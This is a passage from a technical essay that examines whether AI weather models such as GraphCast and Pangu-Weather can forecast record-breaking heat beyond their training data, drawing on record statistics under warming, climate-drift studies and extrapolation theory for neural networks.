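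A weather state can still fall outside the training data even if one of its values, such as temperature or pressure, appears there. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. The remaining data contained plenty of equally low air pressures from mid-latitude storms, but these storms did not help the model forecast the strongest tropical ones. Low pressure often comes with light winds in mid-latitude storms, whereas in the tropics wind rises steeply as pressure falls. Similarly, 41.5 °C in the Sahara comes with different humidity, soil and winds from 41.5 °C in the Central Valley.

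What the network learned from hot deserts may or may not help it in California. The inputs implicitly identify the region, so a network could learn separate rules for separate places, and only an experiment can show whether it does. Wessel and colleagues, who use local thresholds, suggest also analysing how well models generalise from one region to another.

### The record is in the outcome

Zhang and colleagues define extrapolation in terms of the predictor, the input to the network, but their benchmark selects cases by the outcome. A forecast that starts at $t_0$ with lead time $\tau$ counts if the temperature at $t_0+\tau$ breaks the record, whatever the weather was at $t_0$.

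A ten-day forecast for 15 August 2020 starts from the weather of 5 August, when California may have been no hotter than usual. Conversely, Van Velthoven and colleagues note that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. An unusual arrangement of high- and low-pressure systems might bring a mild afternoon, which the benchmark would count as ordinary weather.

Even the network's output may be within its training range when a record is broken. GraphCast, for instance, forecasts six-hour changes. If a morning at 30.5 °C warms by 11 °C, the afternoon reaches a record 41.5 °C, but the training data may contain many mornings at 30.5 °C and many rises of 11 °C. Forecasting the record then depends on how well the network has learned which warm mornings are followed by large rises.

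The distinction between input and outcome is weaker for long heatwaves and short lead times. Twelve hours before a record is set, the surrounding region may already be breaking other records, so the input is more likely to be unusual too. HRES's larger advantage at short lead times is consistent with unusual inputs causing the AI models' errors, but the mismatch in reference data could also explain it. Because each later forecast step starts from the model's own output, the input can also become less like the training data as an extreme develops.

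Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment separates forecasts that start from familiar conditions from those that start from unfamiliar ones better than the April benchmark does. They started one set of forecasts a day before each storm became stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced training data, and another set a day after. In FourCastNet's forecasts from the earlier, familiar states, the storms strengthened for about a day and then nearly stopped strengthening, while in those from the later, unfamiliar states, they weakened. Starting from a familiar state therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of an unprecedented storm, though starting from an unfamiliar one produced a different and worse kind of error. Zhang and colleagues don't report how unusual the starting states were in their own cases, so their results can't be divided this way.

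### Shifted inputs, changed relations and rare cases

Machine-learning researchers usually sort such problems by what has changed between training and use. If $x$ is the input and $y$ the outcome, the probability of seeing them together is

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Either factor can change. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes, so the network receives states that used to be rare or absent, but each state still leads to the same outcomes. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same state leads to different outcomes. Even when neither factor changes, the network learns some cases badly because they are so rare in the training data. Researchers call this data imbalance.

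*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) deliberately shifted the inputs, altering the starting conditions of the storm that hit California's Oroville Dam in 2017 to resemble a pre-industrial or a future climate. A physics-based model provided the reference for how the storm should change. In the future case, two of the AI models, AFNO and especially SFNO, had lost almost all of that change after 24 hours. The shift in starting conditions was much larger than the shift in climate over the few years between the end of training and the 2020 test.

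A changed relation is less of a worry for forecasts a few days ahead, since the laws of physics stay the same, but it can still arise if the input leaves out something that matters. With more carbon dioxide in the air, the same temperatures, winds and humidity lead to a slightly different future, yet a network that receives no carbon dioxide values will give the same forecast. The effect is tiny over a few days but dominates over decades. Beucler and colleagues therefore treat rare weather events and the response to conditions such as higher greenhouse gas levels as separate tasks for AI.

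Records in 2018 and 2020 probably reflect both a modest shift in inputs caused by warming and rare cases that could have happened in the old climate. The benchmark counts both as out-of-distribution. Grouping them makes little difference to someone choosing a forecast, but it matters when explaining errors, because a network can handle rare cases badly without having any special difficulty with values beyond its training range.

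### Which models had trained on 2020

The training periods provide a partial check, because some of the models had less claim than others to find 2020 new:

| Model version | Training data | Was 2020 included? |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather, standard and operational | ERA5, 1979–2017 | No |
| FuXi | ERA5, 1979–2017 | No |
| GraphCast, 2020 forecasts | ERA5, 1979–2019 | No, but 2018 and 2019 were |
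| GraphCast, operational | Fine-tuning on HRES-fc0, 2016–2021 | Yes |

GraphCast's two extra years of training data are a small problem. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided it in their analysis of 2020 by defining records against 1979–2019, so every record lies outside the local range in the training data of all three standard models. In that analysis, GraphCast's typical error on heat records two days ahead was 1.42 °C against ERA5, the same as FuXi's and slightly below Pangu-Weather's 1.48 °C. GraphCast was slightly worse than both at predicting which heat records would occur in ERA5, on a score that combines precision and recall. The models differ in design, so this is weak evidence, but nothing suggests that the extra years helped much. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that the same problem affects any comparison of models with different training periods, including the newer ensembles.

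The operational GraphCast, by contrast, was fine-tuned on six years of data that included 2020, so that year supplied about a sixth of the states. For the first step of a 2020 forecast, both the input and the correct answer were in those data. The records were therefore within the training data for that step by any test, including range and hull.

HRES still had smaller errors on records, and Zhang and colleagues report that errors in the operational forecasts were "fully consistent" with their main result, including a bias that grew with the margin by which the record was broken. The overlap between training and test data doesn't undermine the ranking, because HRES also did better in 2018, a year that neither GraphCast nor Pangu-Weather had trained on.

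However, the explanation doesn't easily account for this result. In their Dubai paper, Sun and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts: approximation error, when the network can't represent the right answer; optimisation error, when training fails to find it; and generalisation error, when the network fits its training data but fails on new data. Failure to extrapolate is a generalisation error, which can't explain a poor forecast of an event in the training data. Some of the operational GraphCast's underestimation must therefore have another source. It could be either of the other two errors, or it could arise because the input doesn't fully determine the outcome and the network was trained to forecast an average.

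There are two possible defences of the novelty explanation. One is that records made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, so the network may hardly have adjusted to them. This is plausible, but it makes rarity the cause rather than novelty. The other is that from the second step onwards the network's inputs were its own forecasts, which it had not trained on in exactly that form. This should matter least at short lead times, where HRES's advantage was largest. A better test would compare the operational GraphCast's errors on 2020 records with its errors on equally large records from 2022 or later, which it had never trained on. If novelty is an important cause, the later errors should be clearly larger.

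## Why a warming climate keeps producing new records

Some of the records in the April benchmark would have been set even in an unchanging climate. The fifth premise of the extrapolation argument is that warming keeps producing additional records, some of which beat the previous ones by wide margins. Most of this premise can be checked with fairly simple mathematics.

### The chance of a record

If the climate is stable and the years are independent, every year in a series is equally likely to have the highest August temperature at a given grid cell. In a series made up of 1979 to 2017 and one later year, the later year therefore has a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of setting a record, whatever the shape of the distribution. The same holds for cold and wind. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) explains the general rule that year $n$ breaks the record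 with probability $1/n$. A century of data should contain only about five records, counting the first year, and a thousand years only seven or eight.

The benchmark covers 244,450 land cells and 12 months, so even without warming a test year should bring a new heat record in about 73,000 combinations of cell and month. (The published counts aren't directly comparable, because they include every record-breaking value but check only two times of day.)

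To add warming, assume that the yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for the largest of many values. The chance that a year's maximum stays below $x$ is then

$$F(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-m)/b}\right)$$

where $m$ sets the position of the distribution and $b$ its spread. The chance that all 39 old maxima stay below $x$ is $F(x)^{39}$, which puts a factor of 39 in front of the inner exponential. Warming the test year by $d$ puts a factor of $e^{d/b}$ there instead. The warmer year therefore behaves like the highest of $e^{d/b}$ ordinary years, and its chance of beating the other 39 is its share of the total:

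$$P(\text{record}) = \frac{e^{d/b}}{39 + e^{d/b}}$$

If $d = b$, the test year counts as 2.7 ordinary years and the chance of a heat record rises to 6.5%. If yearly minima have the mirror-image distribution, the sign of $d$ changes for cold records and the chance of one falls to 0.9%. The formula also gives the chance of beating the old heat record by at least $c$, with $d - c$ in place of $d$, because such a year would still have set a record if it had been $c$ cooler.

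| Warming | Heat record | Heat record by at least $b$ | Cold record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| $0.5b$ | 4.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| $b$ | 6.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| $2b$ | 15.9% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

After warming by $b$, a heat record with a margin of $b$ is as likely as any heat record used to be.

This treats 1979–2017 as a single climate, although it was warming too. For a steady trend of $\nu$ per year and normally distributed values with standard deviation $\sigma$, Fischer and colleagues give the approximation

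$$P(\text{record}) \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\nu}{\sigma}\,\frac{2\sqrt{\pi}}{e^2}\sqrt{\ln\frac{n^2}{8\pi}}$$

For $n = 40$, the factor multiplying $\nu/\sigma$ is about 0.98. A place that warms by 0.03 °C a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, would therefore have about a 2.5% + 2.0% = 4.5% chance of a record. The added chance depends on how fast the climate warms relative to how much it varies. If warming stopped, the chance of a record would gradually fall back towards $1/n$.

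### What the heat and cold counts show

In a stable climate, heat and cold records should be about equally common. In ERA5 for 2020, Zhang and colleagues found nearly five heat records for every cold one. A warming climate should produce more heat records than cold ones, and in the Gumbel formula this ratio corresponds to a shift of about $0.8b$.

That estimate is rough, though. When Zhang and colleagues took the observed weather from HRES-fc0 and kept the old records from ERA5, the ratio fell to 1.6. The two checking times also fall in the warm part of the day in some regions and the cold part in others.

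The overlap between neighbouring cells makes the total number of records vary widely from year to year, but it doesn't change the expected number, which is the sum of the cells' separate chances. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, adds to this variation. Of the study's two test years, 2018 moved towards El Niño and 2020 away from it. This difference makes the agreement between them more reassuring, but they are still only two years of global weather.

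Warming affects how often people encounter the AI models' weakness in forecasting records, but it can't be the whole cause. The models also forecast cold records poorly, even though warming makes those rarer, and HRES's lead in the correlations was larger for cold than for heat. A model biased toward a colder past climate should forecast cold records too cold, but these models forecast them too warm.

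### How often records fall now

Fischer and colleagues measure the effect of warming with a record ratio, the observed frequency of records divided by the frequency expected in a stable climate. For all-time daily heat records over land, in a series they plot from 1950, the ratio averaged about 4.1 in 2016–2024, reaching 5.5 in 2023 and 6.2 in 2024. After 75 years of data, the yearly chance of a new record in a stable climate would be 1.3%, so a ratio of 4.1 means a chance of roughly 5.5%.

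For cold records the ratio was about 0.5 in ERA5 and 0.2 in BEST, a dataset built from temperature observations. Since 2010, 62% of the land surface has had an all-time heat record and 8% an all-time cold record. Monthly averages vary less than daily temperatures, so the same warming stands out more clearly in them, and their heat record ratio reached about 8 in 2011–2020. Rainfall has changed less, with a ratio of about 1.45 for the wettest day of the year in ERA5.

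The projected ratio for daily heat records depends heavily on emissions. By the end of the century, the average across climate models is about 2.9 in a low-emission scenario, 7.3 in an intermediate one and 19.7 in a very high one. In the low-emission scenario, the ratio peaks in the 2030s and then declines, which is consistent with the trend formula.

For some distributions, the margins by which records are broken stay constant or even grow in a stable climate, so a wide margin alone doesn't prove that the climate has changed. But fast warming does make wide margins more likely. The review cites a 2021 study by Fischer and others of week-long heat that beats the old record by at least three standard deviations. Under very high emissions, such events are 2–7 times as likely in 2021–2050 as in 1981–2010, and 3–21 times as likely in 2051–2080.

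The premise therefore holds for heat. Climate change poses two problems for an AI model. One is a slow shift of the whole temperature distribution, which makes ordinary days a little warmer than those in the training data. The other is the rare event far beyond any past value. Retraining on recent years should help with the first problem, but it can do little about the second, because the new data would still contain no event that extreme.

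### AI forecasts in warmer and colder climates

The clearest test of the slow shift comes from Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*. They used AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather to make ten-day forecasts starting from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049, without retraining the models. The 1955 climate was about 1.4 °C colder than that of 2023, and the simulated 2049 climate was about 1.5 °C warmer.

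All three models produced skilful forecasts in all three climates, and their temperature errors in 2049 were comparable to those in 2023. These results are evidence against a strong version of the extrapolation argument, in which a model fails as soon as the weather leaves its training climate. However, the 2049 weather came from a version of the IFS, and AIFS and GraphCast had both trained on IFS data, which may have helped them.

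The forecasts did drift, however. In the 2049 test, AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C per day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C per day, towards the climate they were trained on. Pangu-Weather also cooled by about 0.03 °C per day in 1955 and 2023, so only about half of its drift seems to come from the warmer climate. GraphCast showed little drift in the global average because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans. In the 1955 test, GraphCast and AIFS warmed by about 0.3 °C over ten days, again towards their training climate.

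These drifts are small. Even Pangu-Weather's reaches only 0.14 °C in two days, in a climate much further from its training data than that of 2020. Drift on the hottest days over land could well exceed the global average, but a steady drift would not explain why the AI models made larger errors when heat records were broken by larger margins.

The results of the Oroville Dam experiment were more mixed. Unlike AFNO and SFNO, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather broadly kept the pattern of the added warming throughout the storm. In the milder test, which compared the present with the pre-industrial climate, the AI models mostly matched the physics-based model, in which warming had added 5–6% to the moisture over the dam, but their response to the much warmer climate of the late 21st century was too weak.

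SFNO failed partly because the researchers had warmed the air in its input without adjusting the heights of the pressure surfaces, which rise when air warms and expands. When they also adjusted the heights, SFNO reproduced much of the physics-based pattern, according to *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*. The same adjustment made GraphCast and Pangu-Weather worse. So the result depends on the model and on whether the new state is physically consistent, as well as on how warm it is.

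### Signs of drift in recent forecasts

*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) adds evidence from real forecasts, rather than simulated climates, for the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. Two days ahead, land temperatures were too cold by 0.35 °C in FourCastNet and 0.26 °C in Pangu-Weather. The forecasts looked more like the climate of 15–20 years earlier.

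At nine days, FourCastNet's bias had grown to 0.45 °C, but Pangu-Weather's had shrunk to 0.07 °C, which is odd if that model was drifting steadily towards an older climate. The forecasts also started from American analyses but were compared with ERA5, so some of the two-day bias may be a difference between the datasets.

Landsberg and Barnes found the largest bias in the hottest forecasts. FourCastNet's hottest tenth of nine-day forecasts was 0.91 °C too cold, while its coldest tenth had almost no bias. They suggest that the training data contained too little modern heat. A simpler explanation could be that all the forecasts are 0.45 °C too cold and also vary too little, which makes the hottest another 0.45 °C too cold and the coldest 0.45 °C too warm. The combined errors would be −0.9 °C and zero. Pangu-Weather's errors, −0.34 °C and +0.12 °C, roughly fit the same pattern.

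They also tested ACE2, an AI climate model that takes carbon dioxide levels as an input. It was 0.35 °C too cold for 1996–2010, even though its training data included both the colder years before and most of the warmer years after. Its bias therefore can't come simply from having to predict a climate warmer than any in training. It fits better with Landsberg and Barnes's proposal that predictions are pulled towards the average of the training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison of AI climate models over 1979–2024, also found that some underestimated the warming trend.

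Other studies found little or no decline in accuracy after the training period. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compared the typical errors of GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 in years inside and outside their training periods and found no significant difference. This result is compatible with a small cold bias. If a model's other errors have a typical size of 2 °C, adding a bias of 0.3 °C raises its RMSE only to 2.02 °C, an increase that would be very hard to detect.

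A longer gap between training and use makes the problem easier to see. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Aurora, a large AI weather model, on data from 1959–1968 only and tested it on 1969–2022. Its temperature errors were larger when the temperature distribution was further from that of the training years. Small corrections learned from each newly checked forecast kept its skill more stable. Climate change may not be the only cause of the larger errors, because the observations behind ERA5 also changed a great deal over those decades.

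Ordinary retraining follows the climate only slowly, because extending the training data from 1979–2017 to 1979–2025 moves its midpoint only from 1998 to 2002. Extra training on recent years alone should do more. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) tested a physics-based model steered by AIFS and found that fine-tuning AIFS on 2016–2023 instead of 2016–2020 improved forecasts by up to 10%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from newer data or more data. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) also reports that versions of GraphCast trained on data through 2020 did better in recent years than versions trained only through 2017.

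### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest killed more than 1,400 people. Lytton, Canada, reached 49.6 °C, beating the national record by 4.6 °C. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) attributes the heat to a stalled high-pressure system combined with feedbacks between the land and the air.

Retraining could hardly have prepared a model for this, because at 0.3 °C per decade the climate warms by only about 0.1 °C between 2017 and 2021, a small part of a 4.6 °C margin. As a rough estimate, the Gumbel formula with $b$ = 1 °C gives a margin that large in a given place and month about once in 3,900 years without warming, and once in 1,400 years after 1 °C of warming. But the world has many regions, so an event this rare in any one of them will happen somewhere much more often.

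In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of the heatwave from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and HRES. Across the region, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at lead times up to six and a half days, but the AI models did better in the ordinary summer of 2022. Pasche and colleagues say this "might be a consequence of extrapolation". Three of the five researchers later worked on the April study.

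More than a week ahead, HRES's errors were also larger than in summer 2022, by a factor of up to two, while the AI models' errors were three times as large or more. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the weather itself, and only the difference between the two kinds of model could reflect a special problem with extrapolation. In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had errors about as large as HRES's, and they forecast the drop in temperature after the peak better than HRES.

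The comparison covers three days of one event, and it scores the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0. A later benchmark, *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), reached a different result for another AI model, AIFS, which was the only model to beat HRES at every lead time on the heatwave's highest temperature. Some versions of AIFS were trained on data that included June 2021, so whether this counts as forecasting an unprecedented event depends on which version was tested.

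## How neural networks and physical equations behave beyond past data

The extrapolation argument also depends on the claims that neural networks do not reliably predict beyond the range of their training data and that physical equations have no such limit. Theory supports the first claim, but not the stronger claim that a network's predictions have a cap. The second claim is true of only part of a physics-based model.

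### Different functions can fit the same data

Suppose a network forecasts a town's afternoon temperature from a single number $x$, the temperature on the previous afternoon. In training, $x$ was always between 15 °C and just under 40 °C, and the best forecast was simply the same temperature again (an invented example). At least three functions fit these data perfectly:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x - \max(0,\, x-40), \qquad h(x) = x + 2\max(0,\, x-40)$$

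Below 40 °C the term $\max(0, x-40)$ is zero, so the three functions give the same forecasts, and more data from that range would not help anyone choose between them. After an afternoon at 43 °C, $f$ forecasts 43 °C, $g$ forecasts 40 °C and $h$ forecasts 49 °C.

All three functions are also small neural networks. The expression $\max(0, z)$ is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of such networks. If a unit outputs zero in every training case, a slight change to its parameters leaves the error unchanged, so ordinary training never adjusts it. The unit's output above 40 °C therefore depends on the random numbers the network started with.

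Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, attribute the problem to neural networks' flexibility. A network makes almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, which helps it fit complicated patterns but gives "arbitrary behavior wherever information is missing". Any guarantee outside the data therefore needs an extra assumption. This supports Zhang and colleagues' premise as a reason for caution, because a good score on past weather doesn't guarantee a good forecast of something new. But the forecast won't necessarily be bad or too low, since the network might have learned $f$.

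### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

In practice, training doesn't choose among the possible functions at random. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what a simple ReLU network does far from its data. Take a direction $v$ in the space of inputs and move outwards along it, so that the input is $tv$ with $t$ growing. They proved that for a further step of length $h$,

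$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $f$ is the trained network and $\beta_v$ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The network's output therefore approaches a straight line, and the difference between the output's slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

Any ReLU network must eventually become linear, because it consists of a finite number of flat pieces. The new result was how soon this happens. The proof covers networks with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps, but the researchers also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these networks' predictions.

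This result does not require the slope to be zero at the largest training value. If the slope is positive, the output keeps rising past every value in the training data. A random forest can never predict a value above all those in its training data, because it averages the outcomes of similar training cases. The phrase "implicit cap" would describe a random forest exactly, but none of the AI weather models in the April study is a random forest.

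Linear extrapolation is a poor fit for most relations. The networks that Xu and colleagues tested failed outside the training data on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions, but only when the training data extended in all directions from the origin. If one input had been constant or always positive in training, they got even linear functions wrong. A weather model could have the same problem if hot afternoons in its training data nearly always came with dry soil, because it would have few examples of heat over wet soil to learn from.

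The theorem doesn't carry over directly to weather models. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are transformers, and GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information between linked points. Networks built from other units, such as tanh, also behave differently. A tanh unit never outputs more than 1, so a network that ends in a weighted sum of tanh units has an upper limit on its output. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks can extrapolate well on nonlinear problems, including the motion of bodies under gravity, if their designers build in the right nonlinear step, but GraphCast's designers didn't build in the equations of the atmosphere.

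### What else could produce an apparent cap

If neural networks have no ceiling in general, the cap that Zhang and colleagues infer must have a more specific cause.

One possible explanation is that the training data contain few extreme examples. Suppose one training case in a thousand is extreme and the network forecasts those cases 2 °C too low, while its typical error elsewhere is 1 °C. The extreme cases then contribute 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 to a mean squared error of about 1. Removing their bias would improve the training score by only 0.4%, so training could easily end with most of the bias remaining. This would also explain why the operational GraphCast underestimated records from a year it had trained on.

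Normalisation between a network's layers could also put a ceiling on its forecasts. Many networks, including most transformers, rescale the numbers passing between layers so that each set has the same average and spread. Both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2), which removes the difference in size, so the network's output could level off as its inputs grow. GraphCast is partly protected because it forecasts changes, and even a limited change from an unusually hot morning can take the forecast past the old record. Developers usually rescale the inputs too, by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, but this can't create a ceiling because it turns a higher temperature into a higher number.

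One way to test for a ceiling in a model's forecasts is to warm its input in steps and see whether the forecasts stop responding. The Oroville Dam experiment came close to this test. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather responded to the late-century climate, but too weakly, which looks more like partial damping than a fixed limit.

A network that extends a learned relation in a straight line could also make errors that look like the effect of a cap. For example, the afternoon might warm by 1 °C for each extra degree in the morning within the familiar range, but by 1.5 °C in extreme heat because the soil has dried out. If the afternoon then beats the old record by 3 °C, a network that continues at the old rate forecasts that it will do so by only 2 °C. The shortfall is a third of the true margin, so it grows with the size of the record, as in the April results. However, for this to explain the results,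 the relation would have to steepen for cold and wind too, in every region and season, which seems unlikely.

The last possible explanation is the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. A model trained to forecast an average will underestimate extremes, whether or not they are unprecedented.

### The Lorenz-63 test

A small artificial system makes it possible to remove part of the data and see what a network does there. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a much simplified model of convection with three variables:

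$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

With the usual constants ($\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$, $\beta = 8/3$), the state circles one of two lobes and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Together the lobes form the system's attractor, the set of states it settles into.

In *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, Scher and Messori (2019) asked whether simple networks could learn a Lorenz system from incomplete data. Networks trained on the full attractor could reproduce it almost perfectly. But when the researchers removed part of the attractor from the training data, the networks performed very poorly in that region, according to the November review by Messori and colleagues.

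The result of Xu and colleagues suggests why. A ReLU network tends to continue in straight lines beyond its training data, but the Lorenz equations contain the products $xz$ and $xy$, which curve. Someone who knew the form of the equations but not the constants could estimate $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ from a short, accurate stretch of the same data on one lobe and then predict the other, because the form specifies how the relation continues.

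This is some of the clearest evidence for the premise about neural networks, but it dates from 2019 and used plain feed-forward networks, which are much simpler than today's weather models. It may also exaggerate the problem for weather, because the training data of a global weather model may include similar heat from other regions, while the Lorenz system has no other regions from which a network could learn about the missing states.

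However, a three-variable system may be too easy a test. Balogh, Saint-Martin and Ribes report in *A toy model to investigate stability of AI-based dynamical systems* that networks trained on a single trajectory easily reproduced Lorenz-63 but failed on an extension of it with more variables.

A network can also forecast well without having learned the equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained networks on ERA5 to run the weather backwards. The backward forecasts were useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts. A physics-based model can't do this because friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time runs forwards, so tiny errors grow explosively when the equations run backwards. The networks must therefore be doing something other than solving those equations.

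Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the networks' success to gaps in the training data. ERA5 leaves out small, fast processes, and the networks learn how these usually affect the larger weather patterns without simulating those processes or the errors they cause. This may be why AI models do so well on average, but the learned effects may not hold in unusual weather. The backward forecasts don't test that, because the researchers scored them over all kinds of weather.

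### Failures in other fields

The parallels that the April study cites from other fields differ in how close they are to weather records.

The 2016 paper on image classification concerns classifiers that train on one kind of image and then have to work on another. The new images differ in style, so nothing in them corresponds to a value above a previous maximum. The 2024 protein paper is closer to the problem of unprecedented weather, because it deals with networks that predict how well a protein works when its sequence is far from any in the training data. The paper on language models is a 2023 survey of research on generalisation. It is now of historical interest, since it predates several generations of models.

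Engelke and colleagues also cite the long-standing difficulty of predicting peak river flows. This is perhaps the best parallel, since a record flood, like a record temperature, is a physical quantity beyond its past range. Their review also lists the April study as an example, but Engelke co-wrote both, so the review isn't independent support for the weather result. Together, these cases make it reasonable to expect models to fail outside their training data, but not to expect their errors to be mostly in one direction.

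The usual machine-learning methods for adapting a model to new conditions are of limited help with records. According to the 2026 review, they typically need data from the new conditions, assume that new cases stay within the range of the old ones, or rely on a known causal structure. A record heatwave is by definition outside the range of past data, which rules out the first two. Engelke and colleagues therefore rely on assumptions about how a relation continues past the data.

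### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure the value of an assumption by the largest possible disagreement between two functions that satisfy it and agree on all the training data. For a point 3 °C beyond the data, their formulas give:

| Assumption about the function | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|
| It is a straight line | 0 °C |
| It always rises, by at most 1 °C per degree | 3 °C |
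| It rises or falls by at most 1 °C per degree | 6 °C |
| It always rises, at any rate | Unlimited |

Another approach assumes that the function's slope, or its curvature, stays within the range seen in the data. If the slope in training was always between 0.5 and 1.5, and the function reached 40 °C at the edge of the data, then 3 °C beyond that edge it must be between 41.5 and 44.5 °C. This gives a range rather than a single forecast, but the range reflects the uncertainty that the data leave.

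Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen propose, takes information about the outside from the scatter in the data. Suppose the outcome $Y$ depends on the input $X$ through a function $g$ and some random noise $\eta$. The noise can enter in two ways:

$$Y = g(X) + \eta \qquad \text{or} \qquad Y = g(X + \eta)$$

In the equation on the left, data with $X$ up to 40 °C contain no information about $g$ above 40 °C. In the equation on the right, the noise shifts the input before $g$ acts on it, so if $\eta$ lies between −3 and +3 °C, an outcome observed at $X = 40$ may be $g(43)$. The training data then contain some information about $g$ above 40 °C, but only in the spread of the outcomes, so a model that fits only their average or median will lose it.

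Engression therefore fits the whole distribution. The network $\hat g$ receives $X$ together with a random number $\varepsilon$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y - \hat g(X,\varepsilon)| \;-\; \tfrac12\,|\hat g(X,\varepsilon) - \hat g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\Big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent draws. The first term is small when the forecasts are close to the outcome. The second favours forecasts that differ from each other. On average, their combination is lowest when the forecasts have the same distribution as the real outcomes.

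Shen and Meinshausen proved that engression recovers $g$ up to $x_{\max} + \eta_{\max}$, the largest training input plus the largest noise, which is 43 °C in this example. More noise therefore lets the method recover $g$ further beyond the data. The proof requires that the noise is added to the input before $g$ is applied, that the noise is symmetric, and that $g$ is smooth, curved and either always rising or always falling. Under the same conditions, ordinary regression does not recover $g$ beyond the training data.

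They also tried engression on air-quality measurements, training networks to predict one pollutant from the lowest quarter of another's values. Outside that range, predictions from ordinary regression varied widely from one training run to the next. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the range, then drifted moderately from the measurements.

The gain is smallest for high quantiles, which a warning service would need most. For the quantile at level $\alpha$ (the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\alpha$), the guarantee holds only up to $x_{\max} + \eta_{\max} - Q_\alpha(\eta)$, where $Q_\alpha(\eta)$ is the same quantile of the noise. If $x_{\max}$ is 40 °C and the noise is spread evenly between −3 and +3 °C, the guarantee covers the median forecast up to 43 °C but the 90th percentile only up to 40.6 °C.

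Weather forecasts plausibly contain noise of this kind. An analysis is an estimate that is never exact, and the real atmosphere evolves from the true state, much as in $g(X+\eta)$. Two of the AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2, also train on a score closely related to engression's. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which is engression's score for a single variable. These similarities weaken the April study's prediction that probabilistic models will meet the same limit because they train on the same data, since a model that fits the whole distribution can, in principle, learn more from those data about what lies beyond them. However, the theorem covers one input and a steadily rising or falling function, and nobody has proved anything similar for a global weather model.

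Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, make a different assumption, that the relation between two quantities becomes simple near the edge of the data if rarity replaces the original units. Their method first converts each value into a number that depends on how often the quantity exceeds it. If this happens with probability $p$ (below one half), the number is $-\ln(2p)$. A one-in-1,000 value becomes 6.2 and a one-in-10,000 value becomes 8.5. On this scale, written with asterisks, they assume that for large inputs

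$$\text{median}(Y^* \mid X^* = x^*) \approx a\,x^* + b\,(x^*)^{\beta}$$

with $a$ between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at least 0 but below 1. Extreme-value theory gives reasons to expect this for a wide range of relations, including strongly curved ones. Suppose the data give $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$. For a one-in-10,000 input, the predicted median on the new scale is 0.8 × 8.5 = 6.8, a value that the outcome exceeds about once in 1,800 cases.

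The last step converts this rarity back into degrees, which is hard if the answer is rarer than anything in the data. The method uses the generalized Pareto distribution, which describes values above a high threshold $u$:

$$P(X > u + z \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma z}{s}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

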